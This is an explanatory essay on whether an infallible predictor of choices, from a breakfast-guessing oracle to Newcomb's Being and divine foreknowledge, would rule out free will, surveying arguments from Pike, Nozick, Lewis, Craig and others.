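# Would an oracle that predicts your choices refute free will?

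## What is the oracle supposed to do, and what is meant by free will?

In debates about free will, an oracle, or predictor, is anything that states what a person will choose before they choose it. It might be a god, a machine, a scientist with a brain scanner or a spouse who knows you very well. Suppose that every night an oracle writes down whether you will have tea or coffee the next morning and leaves the card with a neighbour in a sealed envelope. You open the envelope after you have poured your drink. The card has been right every day for years, including days when you changed your mind with the kettle already on. The question is whether such an oracle would show that you have no free will.

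According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, ancient Greek and Roman philosophers worried mainly that people could not act freely if earlier events caused everything they did. Medieval philosophers worried instead about God, who they believed knew in advance how everyone would act. The rise of science turned attention back to causes. The worry about foreknowledge also has a version without God, sometimes called "epistemic determinism". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* gives the example of a wife who knows today that her husband will choose tea over coffee at breakfast tomorrow.

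The oracle must predict a particular choice, so a horoscope that fits any day doesn't count. It must hide its prediction until you have chosen, because someone who reads it first can try to defy it, which is a different problem. It also must not influence your choice. A hypnotist who writes "tea" and then gives you a craving for tea would be just as accurate, but the objection would be to the hypnotism.

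### Senses of free will

Philosophers have traditionally thought of free will as a power to control one's choices and actions, so that they are "up to" the person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) puts it. Many tie this power to responsibility, defining free will as whatever control a person needs to deserve praise or blame. Nobody deserves blame for choosing tea, but the card could also have predicted a blameworthy choice, such as keeping a wallet she finds. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a choice to be up to someone, and there are three main answers.

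Most newcomers would say that free will is the ability to do otherwise, meaning the power, at the time of choosing, to choose something else. You had tea, and you could have had coffee. Hobbes, Locke and Hume read "could" conditionally, so that you could have had coffee if it is true that you would have had it had you chosen it. Nothing about the envelope makes that false. But the conditional reading seems too weak. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luke is agoraphobic, and his fear prevents him even from choosing to go outside. It may still be true that he would go outside if he chose to, so he passes the conditional test, yet he plainly lacks the ability. On a stricter reading, you could have done otherwise only if you could have chosen coffee with everything up to the moment of choice exactly as it was. Luke fails that test, as he should. The strict reading is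 also the one that makes the oracle look like a threat to free will, because the card next door is among the things that must stay as they were.

Another answer is that an act is free if its source is the person who does it. Philosophers usually distinguish this from the ability to do otherwise with a type of thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In a later version by John Martin Fischer, a neurosurgeon named Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will make Jones decide to vote for Clinton if he shows any inclination to vote for Bush. Jones decides for Clinton by himself, and the device does nothing. Fischer concludes that Jones is responsible for his vote, although he could not have decided differently, because the vote came from him.

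Critics, among them David Widerker, Carl Ginet and Robert Kane, reply with a dilemma about prediction. Black's device relies on an early sign of how Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, an incompatibilist (someone who thinks we can't have free will if determinism is true) will say that Jones was unfree before Black got involved. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided for Bush. Defenders have since built cases meant to escape the dilemma, and the dispute continues.

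The remaining answer is that people act freely when they act on their own reasons and nobody coerces them. In the best-known account of this kind, developed by Fischer and Mark Ravizza, the process that produces the act must be responsive to reasons, meaning that the same process could have led to a different act if there had been a good enough reason for it. If your doctor had told you last night that tea interferes with your medicine, you would have poured coffee, but no such news would get Luke out of the house. On this view, irresistible urges, coercion and brainwashing take away freedom, but the mere fact that an act has causes does not.

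Of these, the oracle seems to threaten the ability to do otherwise. If "tea" is already written on the card and the oracle cannot be wrong, it is hard to see how you could still choose coffee. But a card in a neighbour's house does not seem to stop you from acting on your liking for tea. If your reasons had been different, you would have chosen differently, and the oracle, being always right, would have written something different. People with clear reasons are often the easiest to predict. For example, anyone can predict that a shopper who finds the same loaf at two prices will buy the cheaper one.

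It is less clear whether you would be the source of your act. The prediction on the card doesn't prevent that, but the way the oracle made it might show that something else was the source. If the oracle predicted your breakfast from the state of the world a century before your birth, you would have some reason to wonder whether the choice began with you. The oracle's accuracy cannot settle this, because it could be just as accurate in predicting each morning that Luke will stay indoors.

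### Determinism, and two ways of never being wrong

Determinism is the thesis that earlier facts together with the laws of nature fix every later event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives nearly the same definition and adds that there is no agreement on whether the thesis is true. In a music box, the pins on the cylinder and the tension in the spring settle every note before the first one sounds. If determinism is true, everything in the world is settled in advance like this, including what you eat for breakfast.

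Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Suppose a man orders soup because he is hungry and likes soup. A compatibilist can say that he ordered freely even if his hunger, his tastes and the laws of nature made the order inevitable, because being moved by his own hunger and tastes is how he gets what he wants for his own reasons. An incompatibilist would answer that if all this was settled before he opened the menu, or before he was born, the order was never up to him. Both views leave open whether determinism is true.

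PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 59% of the 1,758 philosophers who answered in 2020 accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. About 19% chose libertarianism, the incompatibilist view that people have free will and determinism is therefore false, which is unrelated to libertarianism in politics. Another 11% thought there is no free will. So an oracle that worked by exploiting determinism would probably not, for that reason alone, persuade most philosophers that nobody has free will.

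The other pair of terms, "unerring" and "infallible", concerns the oracle's accuracy. An unerring oracle is never wrong, while an infallible oracle could not be wrong. An uncle who has picked the winner of every cup final he ever bet on is unerring, but any of his bets could have lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) gives a similar example about ordinary knowledge. You believe on good evidence that classes at your university begin on a certain date, and they do. You knew the date in advance, but events could have proved you wrong, so your knowledge did not force classes to begin then. Infallibility is much harder to find in daily life, except in predictions that are true by definition. A guest who announces that the oldest person at the party will be at least as old as everyone else cannot be wrong, but has told you nothing about who will come.

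The distinction matters because the classic argument against free will depends on infallibility. It concerns a God who, according to *Foreknowledge and Freedom, Theological Problem of*, "not only does not but could not" believe a falsehood. Years of correct cards in the envelopes show that the oracle has been unerring so far, but no record of successes, however long, shows that a failure was impossible. Usage of "infallible" also varies. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* applies it to a predictor who is certainly correct in actual fact, which is closer to "unerring" in the sense above.

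### Newcomb's problem

The best-known oracle in recent philosophy is the Being in Newcomb's problem. Robert Nozick, the Harvard philosopher who brought the puzzle into print, wrote a short version for Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, 1974). The Being has correctly predicted many people's choices, including yours, and you are extremely confident in its ability. In front of you are a box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The Being has already made its prediction. It put the million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. It also left the box empty if it predicted that you would decide at random, such as by tossing a coin, which blocks the easiest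 way of being unpredictable. You know all of this, and there are four possible results.

| | The Being predicted one-boxing | The Being predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **You take only the closed box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the Being never errs, the only possible payouts are $1,000,000 and $1,000, because the other two require a wrong prediction. One-boxers rely on this. Two-boxers reply that the million is already either in the box or not, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case.

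William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. Nozick heard of it in 1963 from Martin Kruskal, a friend of Newcomb's at Princeton, and published it in 1969 in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Neither Newcomb nor Nozick insisted that the prediction be perfect. Gregory Benford, who wrote several papers with Newcomb, recalls in Wolpert and Benford (2010), *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, that Newcomb would have taken only the closed box, asking "why fight a God-like being?" Nozick had tried the problem on many friends and students before publishing it. In a passage reprinted in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), he reported that almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was, and many thought the other half "just being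 silly".

Gardner wrote about the problem in his July 1973 column, and Nozick agreed to read more than 650 pages of the letters that readers sent in. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favored taking only the closed box and 37 favored taking both. Five recommended some form of cheating. Thirteen said the conditions of the problem were impossible or inconsistent, and four said the predictor cannot exist because assuming that he does leads to a contradiction.

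Several writers in the smaller groups were really arguing about free will. Some who thought the conditions inconsistent reasoned that if decisions are almost certainly predictable, nobody has free will or makes a choice, yet the problem asks you to choose. Nozick found this hard to accept because choices seem to be what the Being predicts. One of the cheats, the editor of a veterans' magazine, imagined someone scanning the boxes first and never opening an empty one, which he called "a stunning victory for free will". Nozick asked what would prevent the Being from taking the scanner into account.

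Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer, said he would take both boxes without hesitation. He called himself a determinist, but he thought anyone worth calling human would prefer free will if it could exist, and he wanted to cast a vote for it, "however futile". He also expected God to have foreseen this and left out the million. If so, his choice would be no evidence of free will, and even finding the million would show only that the predictor had made a mistake.

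Professional philosophers lean the other way from Gardner's readers. In the 2020 survey, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% towards one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. These percentages cover only 1,071 of the 1,785 respondents, because the rest skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Among the 48 specialists in decision theory who answered, 73% favored two boxes and 21% favored one. The readers who wrote to the magazine in 1973 were not a random sample, so the contrast may not mean much.

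None of these answers settles how the Being predicts your choice. Nozick suggested that it might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain and works out what you will do, or it might be God. The student makes a forecast, meaning a prediction from facts earlier than the choice. A God who sees the future doesn't need to work anything out, because his knowledge comes from the choice itself. Nozick noted that predictable decisions need not have causes, since an uncaused decision might itself cause the earlier prediction. The sealed box and the envelope at your neighbour's house look the same in every case, but whether the prediction counts against your freedom may depend on where the oracle gets its information.

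## How does the argument that a perfect predictor rules out free will run?

Suppose the card in your neighbour's envelope reads "tea" this morning. The argument that you were not free to choose coffee has five steps.

1. Yesterday the oracle predicted that you would choose tea this morning.
2. The oracle cannot be wrong.
3. Yesterday is fixed, so nobody can now do anything about what the oracle predicted.
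4. Therefore you cannot now do anything but choose tea.
5. Therefore you do not choose tea freely.

If the argument works for a choice of tea, it works equally well for a choice of career, however the oracle learned what you would choose. It also assumes that if the card is fixed, your choice is too, and that a free choice requires the ability to do otherwise.

### The short version and its mistake

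People often give a shorter argument that leaves yesterday out. The oracle cannot be wrong, so if it predicted tea, you have to choose tea, and nobody does freely what they have to do. This runs together two claims:

- Necessarily, if the oracle predicted tea, you choose tea.
- If the oracle predicted tea, you necessarily choose tea.

An infallible oracle guarantees only that the whole conditional "if the oracle predicts tea, you will choose tea" is necessarily true. It doesn't follow that the oracle had to predict tea or that you had to choose it. Similarly, if Maria won a race, then necessarily she ran in it, but that doesn't mean she had to run. She could have stayed in bed, and then someone else would have won. The oracle's infallibility likewise leaves open that you could have chosen coffee, and then the card would have read "coffee".

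If the inference from one claim to the other were valid, it would refute free will without an oracle. It is necessarily true that if you choose tea, you choose tea. By the same inference, anyone who chooses tea necessarily chooses it, so people would be unfree merely because they do what they do.

### What the fixed past adds

The full argument needs your choice to be necessary only in the weaker sense that you can do nothing about it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this sense with spilled milk. The milk did not have to spill, but once it has, nobody can do anything about the fact that it did. The entry calls such a fact "now-necessary". If anything about yesterday is now-necessary, the word on the card seems to be.

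The argument then uses a further principle to infer that, because the card is fixed, your choice is fixed too. If nobody can now do anything about one fact, and another fact necessarily follows from it, then nobody can now do anything about the second fact either. For example, if you were born in 2010, you can't do anything about that now. Necessarily, nobody born in 2010 is forty in 2040. So you can't do anything about the fact that you won't be forty in 2040, even though 2040 is still to come.

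The short version of the argument starts from the premise that the oracle predicted yesterday that you would choose tea this morning. It adds that, necessarily, if the oracle predicted tea, you choose tea. It then concludes that you necessarily choose tea, which doesn't follow. The full version starts from the premise that nobody can now do anything about the prediction, adds the same link, and concludes that nobody can now do anything about your choosing tea. It avoids the mistake because its starting premise is stronger and its conclusion is weaker.

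The standard modern version, in the same encyclopedia entry, starts from the assumption that God infallibly believed yesterday that you will answer the telephone when it rings at nine tomorrow morning. Ten steps lead from there to the conclusion that you will not answer it freely. Six of them are definitions or follow from earlier steps. The other four are premises that can be disputed: God's belief was infallible, the past is fixed, whatever necessarily follows from something fixed is also fixed, and a free act requires the ability to do otherwise. Philosophers broadly agree that this argument, or something close to it, is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. So anyone who wants to keep both the infallible oracle and free will has to find a false premise.

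Few have looked for the flaw in the principle that whatever follows necessarily from a fixed fact is also fixed. In an argument about determinism, Peter van Inwagen used a looser version, which required only that nobody had a choice about the link between the two facts. Critics soon found counterexamples to that version, but none seems to exist for the strict one. In 2025, however, Fabio Lampert argued that similar reasoning would make people unfree merely because God knows certain truths that anyone could work out without looking at the world. That result is absurd, so he thinks something is wrong with both arguments, and he suggests that it is the strict principle.

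### Pike's argument about God

The modern debate began with a question about God. Boethius, a sixth-century Roman philosopher, considered the claim that if God knows everything, no human action is voluntary, and eventually rejected it. Pike (1965) revived the problem in *Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action*, arguing that the claim, though counterintuitive, is correct on one way of thinking about God's knowledge. He was warning theologians what that way of thinking commits them to.

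Pendergraft, in *Nelson Pike's Contribution to the Philosophy of Religion*, explains the argument with the example of Jones, who decided to go to the beach last Saturday. God has always known that he would, so God believed it eighty years ago. If Jones was free to stay at home, he could have made God's belief false, given God a different belief eighty years ago, or brought it about that God did not exist. The first is impossible because God cannot be mistaken. The other two are impossible because they would require the world to have been different eighty years ago, and the past is fixed. So Jones was not free.

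The card in the envelope works in much the same way. To pour coffee, you would have to make an infallible oracle wrong, make it the case that the card read "coffee" all along, or make it the case that whoever wrote the card was never an infallible oracle. The difference is that believers have their own reasons for holding that God exists and cannot err, whereas if a machine's card turned out wrong, we would just say that someone had been too quick to call the machine infallible.

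Pike answered the complaint that he had made the old mistake with "necessarily" by saying that he never called Jones's trip necessary. It may be a contingent fact, meaning one that could have been otherwise, that Jones went, that God believed he would go, and even that Jones was unable to stay at home. The argument is meant to show only that the trip was involuntary. Pike also rejected as incoherent the suggestion, which he traced to the sixteenth-century theologian Luis de Molina, that God believed Jones would *freely* go to the beach. Writing "will freely choose tea" on an oracle's card doesn't settle the dispute, which is over whether that prediction could ever be true if the card cannot be wrong.

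### Why a perfect record is not enough

Pike compared God with an ordinary person, Smith, who also correctly believed that Jones would go to the beach. Nobody thinks Smith's belief made Jones unfree. Jones could have stayed at home, and then Smith would have been wrong. But if God held the belief, Pike argued, Jones could not have stayed at home, because doing so would have been incompatible with what God had already believed.

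An unerring oracle, like Smith, doesn't satisfy the second step of the argument, however long its record. For all the record shows, you could still choose coffee with everything up to the moment of choice exactly as it was, including the card that reads "tea", and the oracle would then have made its first mistake. But if the oracle is infallible, the card can't read "tea" while you choose coffee, so for you to choose coffee, yesterday would have to have been different.

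Craig (1987) draws a related distinction in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*. He writes that God's foreknowledge of his choice implies only that he "shall not choose otherwise, not that I could not." This is plainly right for an oracle that never errs. Craig, a Christian philosopher, also applies it to an infallible God, who cannot err. To do so, he has to say that God's past belief would have been different if Craig had chosen differently, which amounts to denying that everything about the past is fixed.

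It is also hard to see how an oracle could be infallible about a choice that is still open. If you might still choose coffee, the prediction of tea might turn out false, even if it never does. For this reason William Hasker, Richard Swinburne and van Inwagen hold that nobody, not even God, can infallibly know in advance what people will freely do. The logician Arthur Prior went further, holding that there is no truth about such choices until people make them. Prior's view alone doesn't defeat the argument. The word on the card may have been neither true nor false last night, but if it is bound to become true, you are in the same position as before. The view helps only if it leads you to conclude that an infallible oracle would have written nothing on the card.

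So the second step assumes a great deal. Someone who was sure on other grounds that you could choose coffee would conclude that the forecaster next door is fallible. To show that it is infallible, its maker would first have to show that you could not choose otherwise, and then the oracle would add nothing to the case against your freedom. This objection might not apply to an oracle that had somehow observed the choice itself.

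### Philosophers who conclude that you are not free

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called Newcomb's problem "a secular, sci-fi successor to the problems of predestination" (quoted in Slezak 2005, *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*). Several writers drew the old theological conclusion from it, that perfect prediction rules out free will.

Don Locke's 1978 argument is nearly the same as the numbered one. Once the predictor has made his prediction, he can no longer make the other one. Locke reasoned that if the predictor is absolutely infallible, it is just as impossible for the chooser to choose anything but what was predicted. He was more cautious about a predictor who has merely been right every time. He thought such a record gives the chooser every reason to believe that he has no choice at all, or else that if he has any freedom, "it is a freedom I am unlikely to exercise." But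 people can be free to do things they are unlikely to do. Most parents are very unlikely to abandon their children at a petrol station, and nobody takes this as a sign that they couldn't.

Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit had reached a similar view in 1972. They held that if a being like Newcomb's predictor existed, his success would be evidence that our apparent ability to choose arbitrarily between the boxes is an illusion. We would have to go on behaving as if we had free choice, but we would not have it. That success would show that people's choices between the boxes are not arbitrary. But hardly anyone who has argued about Newcomb's problem chooses arbitrarily. They take one box or two for reasons, and a predictor who knew those reasons could do well without anyone being unfree. The argument against free will also needs the premise that the chooser could not have acted on the other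 set of reasons, and the predictor's record does not show whether that is true.

### A bet about which side of the bed

In November 2025 a contributor to the web forum LessWrong proposed a test that doesn't need an infallible oracle. On this test, you lack free will over an action if something can predict it with better than random accuracy no matter how hard you try to prevent that. A friend's correct prediction that you will get out of bed tomorrow proves nothing, because you weren't trying to prove her wrong. Suppose instead that she bets you $100,000 that she can predict a day ahead, with more than 75% accuracy, which side of the bed you will get out of each morning for a month. The writer concludes that if she wins, you were not freely choosing your side of the bed, because you couldn't make yourself unpredictable even with that much money at stake.

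The example is stronger than it looks, because you can easily and almost certainly win by tossing a fair coin every morning and obeying it. In a month of thirty days she must be right at least 23 times, and if she can't foresee the coin, her chance of doing that is about 1 in 380. If you lose anyway, something odd has happened. You might have a compulsion about the left side of the bed that makes you choose it even when the coin comes up "right". That would be a loss of freedom, like the agoraphobic Luke's inability to choose to go outside.

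But you might also lose because you never thought of the coin, tried to be random in your head, and did it badly. A strong rock-paper-scissors player can repeatedly beat a beginner by predicting the throws better than chance, yet it would be strange to say that the beginner couldn't have thrown paper instead of rock. Being unpredictable is a skill, and people can lack it while still controlling each throw. The threshold is also a problem, because a predictor who is right 55% of the time over thousands of mornings does better than chance. By this test you would be unfree on all of those mornings, including the 45% on which you did the opposite of what she predicted.

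Or the friend might have foreseen the coin tosses, or seen in advance what you would do each morning. Then she would win whatever method you used. The test would count you as unfree simply because she can always predict you, and whether being predictable makes anyone unfree is the question in dispute.

One commenter replied that the post had the order of determination backwards. When you take two boxes, the commenter argued, you determine the prediction, and the presence of a predictor doesn't change that. A calculator prints 83 when someone enters 71 + 12. You can predict this if you know arithmetic, but your prediction depends on the sum and doesn't influence it. In the same way, the commenter held, a person's reasoning settles the choice, and any correct prediction depends on that reasoning.

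The post's writer was not persuaded, and answered that it would be meaningless to discuss whether the calculator *should* print 83 or 84. In a real choice, you are supposed to be able to take another option until the moment you decide. The commenter responded that a person whose mind ran on a computer would deliberate in the usual way and would not know the result before reaching it, even if the program allowed only one result.

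The two were partly defending different senses of free will. The comparison with the calculator supports the claim that you are the source of your choice, and it explains how a prediction can match a choice without influencing it. It doesn't show that you could have chosen differently if everything up to the moment of choice had been the same. It also raises a question about the third step of the argument, because if the card depends on the choice, the card may not be fixed in the way that spilled milk is.

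### Schlesinger's opposite conclusion

George Schlesinger agreed that perfect prediction and free choice are incompatible, but he rejected the perfect predictor rather than free choice. According to Craig, Schlesinger's argument in *Aspects of Time* (1980) starts from a version of Newcomb's problem in which a friend can see into the closed box from behind.

The friend wants the best for you and always advises you accordingly. Whether he sees the million or an empty box, he knows you would get $1,000 more by taking both, so he will hope that you do. Yet with a perfect predictor, only people who take one box leave with the million, so taking one box seems to be in your interest. It would then be in your interest to ignore a friend who knows everything relevant and advises only what is in your interest. Schlesinger thought this was a contradiction and concluded that if people can freely take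 either option, there can be no infallible predictor.

Craig objects that the friend has overlooked what he knows about the predictor. If the predictor cannot be wrong and the friend sees the million, he knows you will take one box. He can be glad, but he has no reason to hope you will do something else. If he sees an empty box, he knows you will take both, and he can only be sorry. If he sees the million and is asked whether you would lose by taking both boxes, he should say yes, because if you were going to take both, the predictor would have left the closed box empty. So he never gives the advice that produces the contradiction.

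This seems to me the weak point in Schlesinger's argument, but Craig's answer has an odd consequence. He says that if you could see the million and took both boxes anyway, the million would turn out to have been a hallucination or in some way unreal. I can see why someone would rather deny that a perfect predictor could exist.

Some of the readers who wrote to Gardner also rejected the predictor on grounds of physics. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, pointed out that the Being would have to know about every light signal that was going to reach your eyes before you chose, and would have to collect that information faster than light travels. This counts against a predictor that has to work out every influence on you, but it is a much weaker objection to an oracle that only has to predict whether you choose tea or coffee, since few of those signals would change your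 mind.

In 1979, Dennis Ahern found it implausible that people control what God believed in the past, and equally implausible that an otherwise free action becomes unfree simply because someone predicted it, so he left the matter as an unresolved paradox. Craig answers that if a perfect predictor really led to contradictory results, we should deny that one exists.

### Which premise to deny

Boethius and Thomas Aquinas held that God is outside time, so God did not believe anything *yesterday*. This doesn't answer the argument when the prediction is written down. Van Inwagen points out that even a timeless God could create a stone slab inscribed with the prediction that Peter van Inwagen will answer the phone at nine on a certain morning in 2034. The slab would exist in time, as your neighbour's envelope does.

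In the fourteenth century William of Ockham accepted that God had beliefs in the past but denied that all of the past is fixed. Frankfurt and Fischer are among those who reject the last step, from being unable to do otherwise to being unfree. Their cases of hidden devices in people's brains are meant to show that someone can be responsible without being able to do otherwise. The table lists each premise of the full argument with its opponents.

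| Premise | Who denies it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle made its prediction yesterday | Boethius and Aquinas, about God | A God outside time has no beliefs at any date |
| The oracle cannot be wrong | Schlesinger; Hasker, Swinburne and van Inwagen; Prior | Free choices leave room for error, or there is no truth about them yet |
| Everything about yesterday is fixed | Ockham; Craig | What God believed about a choice depends on the choice |
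| Whatever follows necessarily from a fixed fact is fixed too | Lampert, tentatively; perhaps Molina and the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus | Similar reasoning leads to absurd results (Lampert) |
| Someone who cannot do otherwise is not free | Frankfurt and Fischer; arguably Augustine; some compatibilists about determinism | An act can come from the person in the right way without an alternative |

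## How does seeing an outcome differ from forecasting a new one?

If you drank tea yesterday morning, nothing you do now can make it coffee. Yet nobody thinks that remembering the tea today took away your freedom to choose yesterday. You remember tea because you chose it, and if you had chosen coffee, you would remember coffee.

An oracle might know your choice by seeing it, or it might forecast it from your past behaviour. Suppose a time traveller watches you pour tea tomorrow morning, returns to tonight and writes "tea" on a card. Your neighbour also writes "tea", because he has noticed that you drank it on 340 of the last 365 mornings. Both will be right, but her answer depends on what you do tomorrow, while his depends on what you did last year. If you were going to choose coffee tomorrow, she would write "coffee" and he would still write "tea".

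The man has forecast the outcome from earlier facts, while the time traveller has observed it, as you observed yesterday's tea. The argument against free will requires an oracle that cannot be wrong. A forecaster can meet that condition only if earlier facts leave you one possible choice, whereas an observer only has to see accurately what you choose. So whether you are free when somebody has already seen your choice is a separate question from whether you are free when somebody could have worked it out from earlier facts.

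### Where the oracle gets its information

Whether an oracle sees your choice or forecasts it depends on whether the facts it relies on result from the choice or come before it, not on when it makes the prediction. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the American philosopher David Lewis points out that "predicted" need not mean predicted in advance, since we credit new theories with predicting things that people had already observed. He thought Newcomb's problem would be the same if the predictor made its prediction during the choice or even afterwards, provided that the choice had no effect on the prediction. So a detective who works out from last week's shopping that you had tea this morning is forecasting, even though you have already drunk the tea.

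A record of the outcome, such as a photograph or a receipt, results from the choice. An oracle can use one to cheat, by looking through your window at breakfast and then swapping the card in the envelope. A view of the future through a crystal ball or a trip in a time machine also results from the choice, even though it comes first. Craig reports that the philosopher J. L. Mackie traced the causal route in Newcomb's problem from the choice back in time to the prediction, then forward to the money in the box. Craig denies that God's knowledge works like this. In his view, your choice makes it true at every earlier time that you will choose as you do, and God knows all truths. Your choice then causes nothing in the past, but God's knowledge still depends on it, so God counts as an observer in the sense used here.

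A brain scan, like your past choices, comes before the choice it is used to predict. In *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, Gallow describes a version of the puzzle in which an evil genius scanned your brain several years ago, without your knowledge, and used the scan to predict what you would do today. A lot could have changed between the scan and your choice. Some readers who wrote to Gardner worried about this kind of gap. They would try to decide on one box if the predictor was going to make his prediction after they started thinking about the problem, so that he could use that decision, but they would take both if he had finished before they started.

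A later scan leaves less time for a change of mind. But if the oracle scans you as your hand moves towards the tea, you may already have chosen. In that case the scan records your choice, and the oracle forecasts only the pouring. To tell whether an oracle with a brain scanner predicted your choice or only detected it, you need to know when you chose, which isn't always clear even to you.

An oracle might also build a copy of you, put it in front of a kettle and see what it does. This case is harder to classify than the others, so its entry in the table needs some defence. In the last column, you toss a fair coin to choose between tea and coffee, and nothing earlier determines how the coin lands.

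| What the oracle uses | Before the choice, or a result of it? | If the coin decides |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the outcome | A result | Always right, but only after the event |
| A view of the future | A result | Always right |
| Your past choices | Before | Right about half the time |
| A brain scan | Before, unless you have already chosen | Right about half the time |
| A simulated copy of you | Before, because the copy chooses first | Right about half the time |

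### How Nozick's predictor knows

Nozick saw that it matters how the predictor in Newcomb's problem gets its information. In a passage of his 1969 essay that Craig quotes, he considers someone who believes that the predictor looks into the future and sees what you are doing. Such a predictor is no more likely to be wrong than a person watching beside you. In that case, Nozick wrote, "there is no problem. You take only what is in the second box", which is the closed one. The money then depends on what you take, just as it would if somebody filled the box after you chose. The puzzle is hard only if the predictor got its information some other way, so Craig thinks that several writers were mistaken to read precognition into Nozick's original story.

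In his 1974 comments on the letters to Gardner, Nozick mentions the possibility that a decision causes an earlier prediction, and also a predictor that is "seeing ahead" in a block universe, where the past, present and future all exist equally, like places along a road. Such a predictor could be perfect even in a world without determinism. Nozick also pointed out that the laws of nature might fix every event and yet not be "recursive", which means roughly that no step-by-step procedure could compute the results. In that case, nobody could forecast everything even though the world was deterministic.

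Nozick's Being seems to be a forecaster, because it leaves the closed box empty for anyone it expects to decide at random. A forecaster might foresee that you will toss a coin without being able to foresee the result, but an observer would not need this rule, because it would see how the coin lands and fill the box accordingly. *Newcomb's Problem*, a page on LessWrong, objects that the payout should depend on what you take and not on how you decide, and suggests supposing instead that the predictor can foresee coin tosses. If nothing earlier settles how the coin lands, this change turns the forecaster into an observer.

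A forecaster could also work without the rule. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a predictor that knows only the probability, p, that you will take one box, and puts the million in that box with the same probability. On average you win $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p). If you decide by flipping a fair coin, p is one half and you win $500,500 on average. You would get $1,000,000, $1,001,000, $1,000 or nothing, each about a quarter of the time.

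An observer would give you $1,000,000 half the time and $1,000 the other half, which also averages $500,500. The averages are equal for every value of p, so you could not tell from your total winnings over many rounds which kind of predictor you were playing against. But with an observer, you would never take one box and find it empty.

### Twenty tosses of a coin

You could test the oracle next door using the same idea. Each morning for twenty days, you would toss a fair coin and have tea if it lands heads and coffee if it lands tails. If no earlier fact settles how the coin will land, a forecaster has a one in two chance of being right each morning, however much it knows about you, your kitchen and the coin. Its chance of being right on all twenty mornings is 1 in 1,048,576, while an observer who sees each outcome is right every time.

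A perfect score on such tosses is therefore evidence that the oracle has observed them. It is not evidence for determinism, because the test works only if earlier facts left the tosses open. A determinist could reply that earlier facts settled the tosses and the oracle calculated how the coin would land. This is a fair reply about ordinary coins, whose flight is mostly mechanics. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), Lewis thought that coin tosses do involve real chance, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance between the coin and the air. For anyone who doubted that he could find an exactly fair toss, he suggested radioactive decay. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, nothing settles in advance when a particular atom will decay, so a Geiger counter would make a better test than a coin.

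Somebody could know today how tomorrow's toss will land even if nothing has already settled it. John Leslie gives a good argument for this in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991). If a radium atom decayed in 1940, it seems we must say, in ordinary English, that in 1939 it was a fact that the atom would decay the next year. It doesn't follow that anything in 1939 had settled the matter. Someone who sees the outcome knows a fact of this kind, while a forecaster can know only what earlier facts have settled or made likely.

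A perfect score could also be luck. Suppose you initially give the oracle a one-in-a-million chance of seeing the future and assume that otherwise it is guessing. Twenty correct calls would bring you to roughly even odds, and twenty more would make it about a million to one that the oracle sees the future. But it might also be cheating. A reader who commented on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* considered a predictor with 100 successes and no failures. He thought it might be a perfect predictor, a lucky rich eccentric, or a fraud who moved the money after people chose, and he considered fraud the most likely.

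He would probably be right about any oracle you are likely to meet. A fraud of this kind passes the coin test by observing the tosses in the ordinary way before anyone opens the envelope. A cleverer fraud might control the coin so that it matches the card. Keeping the coin in your own pocket and the envelopes in a bank would help guard against both. Another reader asked Aaronson why not conclude that a predictor who is always right has a time machine. Aaronson replied, with a smile, that it was "just old-fashioned common sense that there are no time machines".

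An oracle's record also counts only if you picked the oracle before the tosses. A commenter on *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, imagined a program that creates two predictors for each toss, one saying heads and the other tails, and then deletes the one that was wrong. After 1,000 tosses, the program can present two predictors with perfect records that disagree about toss 1,001. If 1,048,576 people each write down a different sequence of twenty results, one of them will get every toss right.

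### Crystal balls and chance

In his 1980 paper, Lewis deals with the same distinction by asking how confident you should be that a coin will land heads. If you are sure that the coin is fair and that somebody will toss it at noon, you should be 50% confident. Lewis says you should still be 50% confident if you learn that its centre of mass is off-centre and that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, provided you remain sure that the chance of heads on this toss is 50%. Such evidence should affect your confidence only by changing your view of the chance. But if it is now afternoon and a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads, you should be nearly certain that it did, even though you are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%.

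Lewis called evidence "admissible" if it affects your confidence in an outcome only by changing what you think its chances are. A forecaster's evidence is admissible, but the witness's report is not. Lewis thought that, as a rule, everything about the past is admissible. But he noticed that the rule would fail if the past contained people who foresee what chance will bring, or time travellers who have witnessed future coin tosses. Parts of the past would then, he said, be "tainted with futurity". He didn't try to solve this problem and carried on as if it never arose.

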